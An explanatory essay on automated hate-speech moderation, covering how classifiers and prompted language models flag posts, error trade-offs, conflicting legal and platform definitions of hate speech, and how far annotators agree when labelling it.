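# Automated hate-speech moderation: disputed definitions, biased models and the cost to free speech

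## How does automated hate-speech moderation work, and what is the argument against it?

Automated hate-speech moderation uses software to find hate speech online and act on it. Moderation more broadly means checking users' posts against rules and acting on them, by removing a post, showing it to fewer people, labelling it or penalising the account. Hate speech is expression that attacks people because of a group characteristic, such as race, religion or sex. People disagree about exactly where it begins, and much of the case against automation stems from that disagreement.

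Platforms turned to software largely because of the volume of posts. Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items every day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), far more than the company's thousands of reviewers could look at. Pressure to automate also comes from advertisers who shun abusive platforms and governments that set short deadlines for takedowns, according to Behrensen's *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

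For years, moderation software did narrow jobs, such as filtering spam or matching known images of child abuse. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) traces the spread of automated moderation from 2017, when Facebook described using artificial intelligence against extremist material, to 2020, when the pandemic cut the number of human moderators just as social media use rose. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), almost all major platforms now moderate first with classifiers, which are programs that assign a text to a category or score it for that category, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data.

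### One post and one rule

Suppose a woman writes on Facebook: "A man on the train told me Muslims are cockroaches. Nobody in the carriage said a word."

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, on the basis of protected characteristics. These include religion, caste, race, ethnicity, national origin, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious illness. The policy has two tiers. The more severe covers dehumanising comparisons, such as comparing people to cockroaches, and the other covers insults and calls for exclusion. Meta makes an exception for people who repeat someone else's words to condemn or report on them, provided that their intention is clear. Where it is unclear, Meta "may remove content".

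The woman's post contains a banned comparison, but it falls under an exception if a reader takes it as a report. Most human readers would, but she never explicitly condemns the remark, so a strict moderator could call her intention unclear. The rule has also changed. An earlier version banned "expressions of dismissal" such as "I don't like" when aimed at a protected group, but the current list leaves them out.

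Her post can reach the moderation system through a complaint from another user or through proactive detection, in which software scores posts before anyone complains. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) recounts that the company relied on user reports when it began reviewing content, and staff looked at the posts one by one. By October 2023, Meta was proactively finding more than 90 per cent of the content it acted on for most types of violation. It partly reversed course in January 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes focusing proactive enforcement on illegal and high-severity violations and relying more on user reports for the rest. Proactive scanning can take down a post that offended nobody who saw it. Relying on user reports has a different risk, because people can use complaints to target speakers they dislike.

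### Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

The oldest tools are lists of banned words. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) compares them to "find and replace" in a word processor. Users can evade them by changing a word's spelling slightly or choosing a different word. Behrensen gives the example of *Goldstück*, "golden nugget", which German far-right circles use for refugees. A list that included it would also flag coin dealers. The program checks only whether a listed word appears, so a list containing "cockroaches" would flag someone who uses the word as an insult, someone who quotes that insult, and a pest-control firm.

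Classifiers trained on labelled data came next. People called annotators label thousands of posts according to a written guideline. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible, and the platform runs the model on new posts. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) pointed out, the classifier is not given the guideline itself and has to infer it from similarities among the examples labelled unsafe. It therefore inherits whatever definition the annotators used. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) noted that researchers' definitions differed enough to make their datasets incompatible, so that some messages in one team's hate-speech category would not have qualified for another's.

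A good classifier of this kind uses context within the post. Language models such as BERT, which represent each word according to the words around it, can tell whether "cockroaches" means insects in a kitchen or is a name for people. They do worse with sarcasm and with dog whistles, phrases whose hostile meaning only insiders recognise, according to Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Meta's exception for reports of abuse would work in such a system only if the training data contained enough posts like the woman's and the annotators had marked them as permitted. When the company changes its rule, the existing labels still reflect the old version, and Palla and colleagues observe that relabelling the data is often impractical.

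With a large language model, a platform can supply its written policy instead of labelled examples and ask whether a post violates it. This is called policy-as-prompt. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes a permissive prompt and a restrictive one. Under the permissive prompt, the model should remove content "only when it explicitly dehumanizes people" on grounds such as race or religion, and leave crude or provocative posts alone. Under the restrictive prompt, it should remove anything with slurs or derogatory language "regardless of intent" and, "When in doubt, remove." The woman's post dehumanises nobody, so it has a good chance of staying up under the first prompt and almost none under the second. The platform can switch between them without new labels or retraining.

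A prompt can also include information from outside the post. The example in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model can also write reasons for its verdict, which a word list cannot do. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, lists potential benefits including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better coverage of less-resourced languages. The risks it lists include bias, invented output and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

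Platforms still use older classifiers because they cost less to run. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its prompted model was too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform it. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which posts the larger model examines. Kath and colleagues describe the same arrangement across the industry, with language models reserved for borderline cases. But the balance is shifting, as Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxicity, is closing down. Toxicity here means rude or hostile text likely to drive people out of a conversation, whether or not it targets a group.

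A model given a written policy still has to interpret it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, argue that no policy in ordinary language can anticipate every case, so the model resolves the remaining ambiguity when it classifies a post. The policy's wording and punctuation can also change the model's verdicts. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on playlist requests drawn from a set of 2,115 that users had typed into a music platform. A version of the policy with altered punctuation and a more concise version gave almost identical accuracy, about 79 per cent, but different verdicts on some requests, an instability that an overall score can hide. Neumann and colleagues add that the model developer's own instructions take priority over the platform's prompt where the two conflict.

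### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these systems score a post before deciding whether it breaks a rule. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, takes the rule and the post and computes a score between 0 and 1 from the relative probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No". The score estimates how likely the post is to break the rule, so a post that scores 0.9 is not necessarily more hateful than one that scores 0.6.

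A threshold turns the score into a decision. In the notation of *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, *q* is the prompt, made up of instruction, policy and content, and *y* = 1 stands for a violation. The system flags the post when

P(*y* = 1 | *q*) ≥ τ.

Engineers set the threshold τ to reach a target precision or recall on posts whose correct labels are known. In an invented example of what those targets measure, 1,000 of 100,000 posts break the rule, and the classifier flags 1,200.

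| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 800 | 400 (false positives) | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 98,600 | 98,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a permitted post that the system flags as hate speech, and a false negative is a hateful post that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule: 800 out of 1,200, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 80 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99.4 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99 per cent. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, warns that a platform could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of these three measures. Meta's figure of 90 per cent found before a report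 is none of them, and it does not show how much hate speech the software missed or how many of the removals were mistakes.

Suppose the engineers raise the threshold and the classifier now flags only 500 posts, 450 of them correctly. Precision rises to 90 per cent and recall falls to 45 per cent. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports the same trade-off in tests on tweets in several languages, where no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Even among the half per cent of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38 per cent on average were offensive without targeting a protected group. The scores still ranked tweets well enough to help human reviewers decide which to check first, a more modest use than automatic removal.

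The problem is worse because hate speech is rare. At the original threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only 0.4 per cent of permitted posts, but on a platform with a billion posts a day and the same proportions, that would be about four million posts a day.

### Action and appeal

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Kayyali describes hate-speech classifiers that removed posts automatically only at a very high level of confidence and sent them to a reviewer at a lower one. Such a system would remove the woman's post automatically if it got a very high score. If the score were middling, the post would go to a reviewer, and the software could later learn from the reviewer's decision.

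Meta sums up its options as "remove, reduce and inform". Removal takes a post away from everyone, while reduced visibility leaves it online but shows it to fewer people. Reduced visibility is the milder penalty, but it is harder to contest because the woman could find her post still online and not know that hardly anyone had seen it.

If Meta removes the post, she can appeal. Meta is moving more of its enforcement to advanced AI, but it promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to keep reports and appeals, and to have people make the final decision when a user appeals against the disabling of an account. For a single post, it promises an appeal but does not specify whether a person or an AI system will decide it. In October 2026 the Oversight Board, which is preparing guidance for the whole industry, asked for advice on when people should review cases, how appeals should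 work and how outsiders might audit these systems. Appeals may do little in practice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, relays reports from researchers who follow moderation in Arabic that the ways to seek a remedy have almost completely broken down.

### The critics' argument

Critics object to automated hate-speech moderation for several reasons. York and McSherry, writing for EFF, cite a 2025 joint declaration in which free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional bodies warn of "over-removal, discrimination and censorship". Kiritchenko and colleagues found in the research literature that detectors with high test scores could still silence under-represented groups in actual use. Behrensen worries about who controls the tools. Their concerns can be arranged into an argument with five premises and a conclusion.

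1. Every detector needs a definition. Somebody has to choose the words on the list, write the guideline for annotators or draft the prompt. Even software that groups posts without any labels leaves a person to decide which group to take down. A detector that worked without such a choice would refute the premise, but it is hard to imagine one.

2. Definitions of hate speech are contested, and they change. Laws, company policies and philosophical accounts that give opposite verdicts on the same post would confirm this. Differences of wording would not be enough. If nearly all definitions agreed about nearly all the posts that platforms remove, the dispute would concern only a fringe.

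3. Labels and prompts settle the dispute out of the speaker's sight. The woman on the train can read Meta's policy, but she cannot inspect the labels, the prompt or the threshold. Chance and Chang make the point about OpenAI's moderation service, whose categories are public and whose decision boundary is not. The evidence to look for is how often annotators disagree, and how often two models or two prompts reach different verdicts on one post. Near-unanimity would leave little to settle in private.

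4. Models add social bias. A classifier may come to associate a dialect, or the mere name of a group, with hatefulness. Audits can check this by holding a text's meaning constant and varying only the dialect or the group. A gap in scores would support the premise. If scores matched once the meaning did, or if a simple correction closed the gap, it would lose most of its force.

5. At scale, the errors fall on legitimate speech, and they fall unevenly. The relevant records are the share of removed posts that platforms restore on appeal and the findings of independent reviewers who check random samples of removals, broken down by language and group. The premise would fail if platforms removed posts automatically only at very high precision, or if human reviewers caught most false positives first.

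6. Therefore automated removal suppresses speech at a cost that needs justifying. Part of this is measurable, including any chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear a penalty. Part of it is moral: whether a company that removes a post wrongs the speaker, and how that wrong weighs against the harm that hate speech does when it stays up.

In this argument, "legitimate" speech can mean speech that the platform's own rules permit or speech that the law permits, and over-removal can mean removing either kind. A platform may ban a good deal of lawful speech, so a moderator can apply its rules perfectly and still remove something lawful. Error counts based on the platform's rules leave out those removals.

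The conclusion is also weaker than the claim that automated moderation is wrong, and some of the critics intend it to be. York and McSherry accept that software can spare human moderators from seeing horrific material, and they ask under what conditions companies should use it. Behrensen thinks any platform needs moderation if people other than trolls are to use it, but calls the result a genuine dilemma because better software would not remove the danger. A system that could recognise coded racist messages could also recognise the coded messages of dissidents in Iran or China if someone hostile to them supplied the definition. If that is right, reducing bias and error makes it more important who writes the rules.

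## Why is there no agreed definition of hate speech?

The critics' second premise is that definitions of hate speech are contested. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* acknowledges that international human rights law has no universal definition. One reason is that the people who wrote the existing definitions had different purposes. Treaty drafters were deciding which speech states must outlaw, while American judges were deciding which speech was protected from such laws. UN officials wanted to tell their staff what to look out for, and companies such as Meta wanted to list what they would refuse to host.

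### The legal definitions

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) obliges states to outlaw advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it incites "discrimination, hostility or violence". The article does not use the phrase "hate speech". Faith4Rights' *Threshold test* (2022), a short guide to how UN experts read the article, defines hatred as intense and irrational enmity or detestation towards a group. Advocacy requires an intention to promote that hatred publicly, and incitement means statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against the group's members.

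The guide draws on a document that experts adopted in Rabat, Morocco, in 2012, after a series of workshops run by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR). OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013) contains a test for deciding when a statement is serious enough to be a crime. It has six parts, and a statement must satisfy all of them:

1. Context: the social and political conditions in which the person spoke.
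2. Speaker: the person's standing and influence over the audience.
3. Intent: negligence and recklessness do not suffice.
4. Content and form: how direct and provocative the statement was, and in what style.
5. Extent: how public it was and how many people it reached.
6. Likelihood, including imminence: a reasonable probability that the statement would lead to action against the group.

Only the fourth part is mainly about the words, so a classifier that receives only the text of a post has little evidence about the other five.

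Not all states have accepted even this much. The United States ratified the treaty on condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects. Australia kept the right to pass no further laws on the subject, in a reservation that Coleman reprints in *International 'Hate Speech' Provisions*. Other treaties prohibit more than the Covenant does. Article 4 of the convention against racial discrimination, for example, prohibits spreading ideas of racial superiority, whether or not they incite anyone (Alkiviadou, 2020). In 2012 the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression blamed an "unclear normative environment" for the differences between national laws.

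The UN's working definition, from its 2019 strategy on hate speech, is much broader than Article 20(2). It covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. The list of traits includes religion, ethnicity and gender, but it ends with "other identity factor", so it is open-ended. The definition does not require intent, incitement or a risk of harm. But it does not call for states to ban everything it covers. Under UN guidance, reproduced in the Carter Center's database of election standards, states may restrict some hate speech below the level of incitement if the restrictions meet strict conditions of legality, legitimate aim and necessity.

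American law has no category of hate speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. This test protects speakers who want a riot but have no chance of starting one, as well as those who start one unintentionally. Threats and targeted harassment fall under separate rules, which apply whether or not the victim belongs to a protected group. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017) the Court again refused to create a First Amendment exception for speech that demeans people because of race or religion.

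German law on hate speech protects human dignity and public peace. Section 130 of the criminal code covers statements about national, racial, religious or ethnic groups, "sections of the population", and individuals who belong to them. It punishes anyone who incites hatred against such a group, calls for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or attacks its members' human dignity by insulting or maliciously maligning them. The statement must also be capable of disturbing the public peace, though the prosecutor need not show that it disturbed anyone. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. Other paragraphs of the section cover denying or playing down Nazi crimes.

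The European Court of Human Rights reviews whether a national conviction violated the speaker's freedom of expression, rather than applying its own criminal definition of hate speech. Since 1976 it has held that this freedom includes ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". It refuses any protection to people who use the freedom to destroy the rights of others, as it has with Holocaust deniers. Most cases are less extreme, and in those the Court weighs the circumstances. In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009) it considered the leaflets of a far-right party leader, one of which demanded that Belgium send non-European job-seekers home. Belgian courts had sentenced him to community service and barred him from parliamentary office for ten years. The Court found no violation, by four votes to three. The majority held that incitement to hatred need not involve a call for violence or any other crime, and that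 an election campaign made the slogans more harmful. On that view, a politician's words may deserve less protection during a campaign, when American law would protect them most.

### One platform's rule before and after January 2025

Platform rules are written more like lists than laws. Meta's policy lists particular kinds of insult and comparison, with examples of each. Most entries depend on the words used and whom they target, so a moderator who finds a banned comparison does not have to show that the user meant harm or that violence was likely. This makes the policy quicker to apply, and the company can change it by editing the list.

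On 7 January 2025, Meta replaced its hate speech policy with one on "hateful conduct". It kept the general definition, direct attacks on people because of protected characteristics, but changed the lists below it a good deal. The old policy (Meta, 2024) and the new one differ on the following statements, among others.

| Statement | Before the revision | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate" a protected group | Banned | No longer on the list |
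| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Banned | Allowed |
| A protected group does not exist | Banned | No longer on the list |
| Women should not serve in the military | Banned as economic exclusion | Allowed |
| Most immigrants are thieves | Banned | Allowed |
| Most immigrants are rapists | Banned | Banned |
| A protected group are cockroaches | Banned | Banned |

The line about thieves shows how a small policy edit can change what users may say about immigrants. Meta protects immigrants only from attacks in the more severe of its two tiers. Until January 2025, that tier covered all allegations of criminality. Meta then moved the less serious allegations to the milder tier, which covers attacks based on characteristics such as race or religion but not immigration status. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) traces this effect, which a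 user could easily miss when reading the new policy. The Board also points out that a revised policy applies to everything on the platform, so the change affected old posts as well as new ones.

Meta also changed the reasons it gives for its hate-speech policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had deleted a sentence saying that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may in some cases promote offline violence. Meta kept the opening statement that people speak more freely when they do not feel attacked. It did give a reason for newly allowing users to call people mentally ill, citing political and religious discourse about "transgenderism and homosexuality".

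The editing left at least one inconsistency. The introduction to the current policy still prohibits "expressions of contempt or disgust", but the detailed list now gives only one kind of example, expressions that the group makes the speaker sick. A moderator deciding on "I hate Muslims" could cite the introduction to remove it or the list to leave it up.

On 23 April 2025 the Oversight Board published its first decisions since Meta revised its rules, covering 11 cases. In an accompanying statement, *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board complained that Meta had announced the revision "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not told the public what human rights checks, if any, it had made beforehand. The revision did not change the outcome of any of the cases. But the Board asked Meta to study how the new rules might affect immigrants and LGBTQIA+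 people, and to report every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism", arguing that rules must be worded neutrally to be legitimate.

Meta replied in June 2025 that it had assessed the risks before the change. On the disputed word, an update to Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) argued that explaining the rules clearly may sometimes require language that some people find offensive. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta was still "assessing feasibility" on both requests. In late November 2026, the policy still contained the word and the permission it explains.

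### What the definitions disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about which groups to protect. Article 20(2) covers nationality, race and religion. Meta's list is longer, but it has no equivalent of Germany's open-ended "sections of the population", and it includes age only in combination with another trait. In 2024, YouTube's policy also included immigration status and veterans. These lists reflect judgements about which groups have suffered enough, or are exposed enough, to need special rules, and the dictionary meaning of a term cannot settle those judgements. Meta gives immigrants an intermediate status as a compromise between protecting people and leaving room to argue about immigration policy.

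Definitions also differ on whether hate speech depends on the speaker's intent, the content of the speech or its effect. The Rabat test requires all three. Section 130 requires a potential effect, and a platform's ban on a slur is mostly about content. The Oversight Board split along these lines in an April 2025 decision about a Polish meme. A far-right party campaigning against the European Union's migration pact had used the word *murzyn* for a Black man. Meta had left the word off its list of slurs because it considered the term historically neutral and worried that a ban would catch similar-looking words. The majority of the Board, citing Polish dictionaries and Black-led campaigns against the word, called it a slur and wanted the post removed.

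The members also differed over what harm would justify that. The majority argued that a slur repeated across a platform makes discrimination and violence more likely, even if no single post does, and that a company that waited for imminent violence would act too late. The minority replied that this idea of cumulative harm was "so elastic as to depart from requirements of basic causation". Both groups appealed to the Rabat plan but applied it differently. The majority used its six factors as a guide to risk, and said that a private company may remove speech that a state could not make criminal. The minority wanted the requirement of likely and imminent harm applied strictly.

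A post can also express hostility indirectly. The other post in the same decision came from Germany and said that people should stop coming because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta bans the claim that most immigrants are rapists but allows the claim that some are. Its internal guidance tells reviewers to leave a post up when they cannot tell which the user means, so Meta left this one up. The majority of the Board thought that the phrase, without a word such as "some", plainly described immigrants in general. The minority disagreed and thought that users should not have to explain themselves so carefully.

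The majority recommended reversing the presumption, so that a user would have to make clear that an accusation covered less than half of the group. Meta declined in a June 2025 update to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), arguing that the reversal would restrict legitimate speech. Meta allows accusations even against "lots of" a group. The dispute arose again in September 2026 in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. Someone had posted a fabricated video of a Scottish councillor saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The disagreement was over what an ordinary listener would take the words to imply. Meta read them as an accusation against some refugees, the majority of the Board as an accusation against refugees as a group, and the minority as an attack on the councillor's supposed opinions.

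The last dispute is over whether attacks on beliefs count as hate speech. Meta's rule protects people, not concepts, so a user may say that Islam is false or harmful but not that Muslims are vermin. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, took a similar position in 2011 when it held that blasphemy laws are generally incompatible with free expression. But people often use a religion's name when they mean its followers. In *Norwood v. United Kingdom* (2004), a member of the far-right British National Party had put a poster in his window with the words "Islam out of Britain" and a picture of the burning Twin Towers. A literal reader could have called this an attack on a religion, but the European Court treated it as an attack on all Muslims in the country and refused it any protection.

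Meta makes exceptions to its own distinction. It may remove an attack on a belief or institution if the attack is likely to contribute to imminent harm to the people associated with it, considering factors such as a recent history of violence. Criticism of governments creates a similar problem, since people who accuse "the Russians" of a crime may mean the Russian state. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Sets Out Nuanced Approach to Allow Content Criticizing State Actions* recommended an exception for such cases. Under the proposal, a reference to soldiers, police or the kind of atrocity that states commit would indicate that the user meant the state. Meta has put off its next update on the idea until early 2027.

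### "Immigrants should all be sent home"

Suppose a Facebook user with a few hundred followers posts only the sentence "Immigrants should all be sent home". The word "all" makes it clear that the user means the whole group rather than most of it. Five of the rules would probably treat the post as follows.

| Rule | Probable verdict | Deciding element |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 20(2), with the Rabat test | Not incitement | Likelihood of imminent harm |
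| UN working definition | Hate speech | Discriminatory content, with an open list of groups |
| *Brandenburg* | Constitution protects it | No imminent lawless action |
| Section 130 | Usually not a crime | Whether it denies immigrants' human dignity |
| Meta's policy | Allowed | Immigration status |

The post is a weak case of incitement under the Rabat test. "Immigrants" is not a national, racial or religious group, although a court might decide that the word stood for one. The user's intention is uncertain and the audience is small. Above all, nothing suggests that anyone will act on the post soon. If a popular politician said the same words to a crowd outside a hostel for asylum seekers during a riot, these facts would change, and the verdict might too. The UN's working definition does not take that difference into account. It would probably cover both statements, since each calls for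 treating people worse because of where they come from.

The American answer is unusually clear because the Supreme Court has ruled on a case involving words very close to the test sentence. It overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had declared in a filmed speech that Black people should go back to Africa and Jews to Israel. He also talked vaguely of taking revenge if the government continued to suppress white people. The Court objected to an Ohio law that punished advocacy whether or not it was likely to produce immediate lawbreaking. A demand for deportation is even further from incitement if the speaker wants the government to carry it out lawfully.

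Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar slogan in 2010. Members of a far-right group in Augsburg had put up posters announcing a campaign to repatriate foreigners, for the sake of a German city worth living in. Lower courts convicted them under section 130. The Constitutional Court set the convictions aside because the poster did not clearly present foreigners as inferior, and judges may not punish a speaker on the worst reading of a statement without giving good reasons for rejecting milder ones. A post calling for immigrants to be rounded up without legal process would be more likely to lead to a conviction, as a call for arbitrary measures. The Belgian slogan in *Féret* was hardly harsher than the Augsburg poster, yet the European Court upheld that conviction. The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because the European Court was deciding whether Belgium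 could punish the speaker, not whether every state must.

Meta prohibits calls for exclusion, and the sentence is one, but the prohibition does not protect people on the basis of immigration status, nor did it before January 2025. If the user wrote "Muslims" instead of "immigrants", the ban would cover the sentence, although the policy also says it allows some exclusionary language in political discussion. Meta also sometimes treats a word as a proxy for a protected characteristic, so a reviewer who thought "immigrants" meant people of a particular race in that country could still remove the original sentence.

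Four of the five rules therefore do not prohibit the post, but for different reasons. A larger audience would affect the verdict under Rabat but not under Meta's rule, and a different noun would affect the verdict under Meta's rule but not under the American one. The label "not hate speech" does not record these differences, so a classifier trained on it would not learn them.

### Is the concept too vague to use?

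The legal theorist Alexander Brown thinks it is a mistake to look for a single definition. In his two-part 2017 article *What Is Hate Speech?*, he first challenges the assumption that hate speech must have something to do with hatred. A person can use a racial slur out of contempt, out of fear or to amuse friends, and the slur need not make any listener hate anyone. If such cases still count as hate speech, hatred is not essential to it.

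Brown then argues that hate speech has no other defining feature either. He borrows the idea of family resemblance from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games such as chess, football and patience share no single feature that makes them games. They overlap as members of a family do, when some have the same nose and others the same walk. Meta's list illustrates this for hate speech. A slur may assert nothing, Holocaust denial makes a claim about history and may contain no insult, and a call to expel a group may be polite. Each resembles some of the others in its target, tone, message or likely effects, but it is hard to name a feature that all of them share and nothing else has.

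All hate speech concerns people as members of a group, which is an obvious objection to Brown's account, but this feature is too broad to define hate speech because a census shares it. A definition would also have to say that hate speech attacks the group, and the disputes about intent, effect, implication and belief are largely disputes about what counts as an attack. A more serious objection is that resemblance has no natural cutoff. Harsh criticism of a religion resembles religious hatred in some ways, and a moderator cannot tell from Brown's account alone how much resemblance is enough.

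Brown's argument still allows for regulation. He thinks people should treat hate speech as a varied collection of phenomena and choose different responses to different parts of it. This already happens to some extent in law. Section 130 bans particular acts rather than "hate speech" under that name, so a judge can apply it without knowing what all hate speech has in common. Brown's argument is a bigger problem for a classifier that gives every post a single hate-speech score, because that score depends on hate speech being one thing that can be measured.

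Nadine Strossen, a law professor and former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *HATE* (2018) that laws against hate speech are bound to be vague because they rest on ideas that people judge subjectively, such as hatred, insult and dignity. Speakers cannot predict what will get them into trouble, so they also avoid speech that is legal. The vagueness also gives officials wide discretion, which Strossen expects them to use against dissenters and minorities more than against the powerful. She would let governments punish speech only when it directly causes specific, imminent and serious harm, much as *Brandenburg* does.

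One of Strossen's examples is a speech code that the University of Michigan adopted in 1988. It prohibited speech that "stigmatizes or victimizes" people on grounds such as race. When a federal judge asked how the university would distinguish such speech from speech that was merely offensive, its lawyer answered, "very carefully". The judge struck the code down in 1989. Strossen reports that white students accused Black students of racist speech in more than twenty cases during the roughly 18 months the code was in force.

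Defenders of regulation can reply that nearly all legal concepts have unclear boundaries. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic example in 1958, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, and people can argue about roller skates, but that does not make the rule useless. Courts apply "negligence" and "reasonable doubt" every day without precise definitions. Even Strossen's preferred standard requires someone to decide what is "imminent" and what is "likely". American judges have given those words a fairly stable meaning over decades of cases.

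This reply works only if hate speech has a core case as clear as Hart's car. If a leader tells an angry crowd outside a mosque that Muslims are cockroaches and that they should burn the building down now, all five rules condemn it. But this core is very small, and a prosecutor could charge the leader with incitement without using the idea of hate speech. If someone merely posts "Muslims are cockroaches", the rules no longer agree about punishment. American law protects the post, and the post would probably not meet the Rabat test, but Meta removes it and a German court might well convict the person who wrote it.

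People who disagree about what to do with a statement may still agree about what it is. An American judge who protected the post could readily call it hateful, and would deny only that the state may punish it for that reason. Much of the variation between laws is of this sort, so not all of it is evidence of disagreement about what hate speech means. Open dehumanisation and slurs aimed at people because of race or religion seem to be core examples of hate speech, whether or not the law punishes them.

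Brown can accept this, since a family can have some members that everyone recognises. Strossen's claim that the vagueness is beyond repair looks too strong, because a rule against comparing people to insects is about as clear as a rule against vehicles. But Meta's attempts at precision support her in another way. The company makes its rules clear by drawing lines between "thieves" and "murderers" or between 49 and 51 per cent of a group, and these lines often seem arbitrary. Where it uses broader terms such as "contempt", the rules are uncertain again.

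The part of her argument that holds up is about where the uncertain cases lie. Whether a park allows roller skates is a minor matter, but the unclear cases of hate speech include much of the public argument about immigration, religion and gender, where mistakes do the most harm. The Oversight Board can commission research, consult linguists and publish dissenting opinions, yet it still divided over a meme and a slogan. The definitions alone are not enough to determine how many of the posts that platforms remove are as doubtful as those two. But a classifier can settle the same doubtful question in thousands of posts before anyone notices it, whereas a court would hear the speaker and give reasons for its decision.

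## Do people agree on what counts as hate speech when they label it?

People could follow conflicting rules and still label posts the same way. If almost everyone agreed on which posts were hateful, a classifier could learn that shared judgement, and the disputes between lawyers would matter much less. Researchers can test this because dataset builders usually ask several annotators to label the same post separately.

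### How to measure agreement

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label the same 100 posts.

| | B: hate | B: not hate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: hate | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A: not hate | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 80 posts, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But they would agree on many posts even if they never read them. Each says "hate" a quarter of the time. If they gave out labels at random at that rate, both would say "hate" on 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the posts and "not hate" on 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which makes an expected agreement of 0.625. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

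κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for larger groups of annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles ratings on a scale.

These measures have a known weakness when one label is rare, one of the criticisms listed in *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026). Suppose A and B both say "hate" on only 2 posts, both say "not hate" on 90, and disagree on the other 8, with each saying "hate" on 4 of them. Raw agreement rises to 0.92, but kappa falls to 0.29. Kappa can therefore be low even when annotators agree on most posts, and its values are hard to compare across datasets with different proportions of hate speech. Still, kappa reflects disagreement over which posts are hate speech that raw agreement can hide. In the first example, 35 posts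 were labelled "hate" by at least one annotator, but only 15 by both.

### What a majority vote hides

A classifier usually needs one label per post, so dataset creators have to decide what to do when annotators disagree. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. For 48 of them, the creators took a simple majority; for 27, they brought in extra annotators; and for nine, they discarded the disputed posts. The creators of 78 datasets did not report who the annotators were.

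Suppose 40 per cent of people would call a certain post hateful. If three people chosen at random vote on it, the chance that at least two say "hate" is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35.

Suppose 40 per cent of people find a post hateful, and three randomly chosen annotators label it by majority vote. The post will be labelled "hate" about 35 per cent of the time and "not hate" about 65 per cent of the time. Neither label shows that opinion is divided. In 22 per cent of cases all three annotators vote "not hate", so even the individual votes show no disagreement. Adding annotators makes the result more predictable, but it also makes the minority view less likely to decide the label. The chance of a "hate" label falls to 32 per cent with five annotators and to about 2 per cent with 101.

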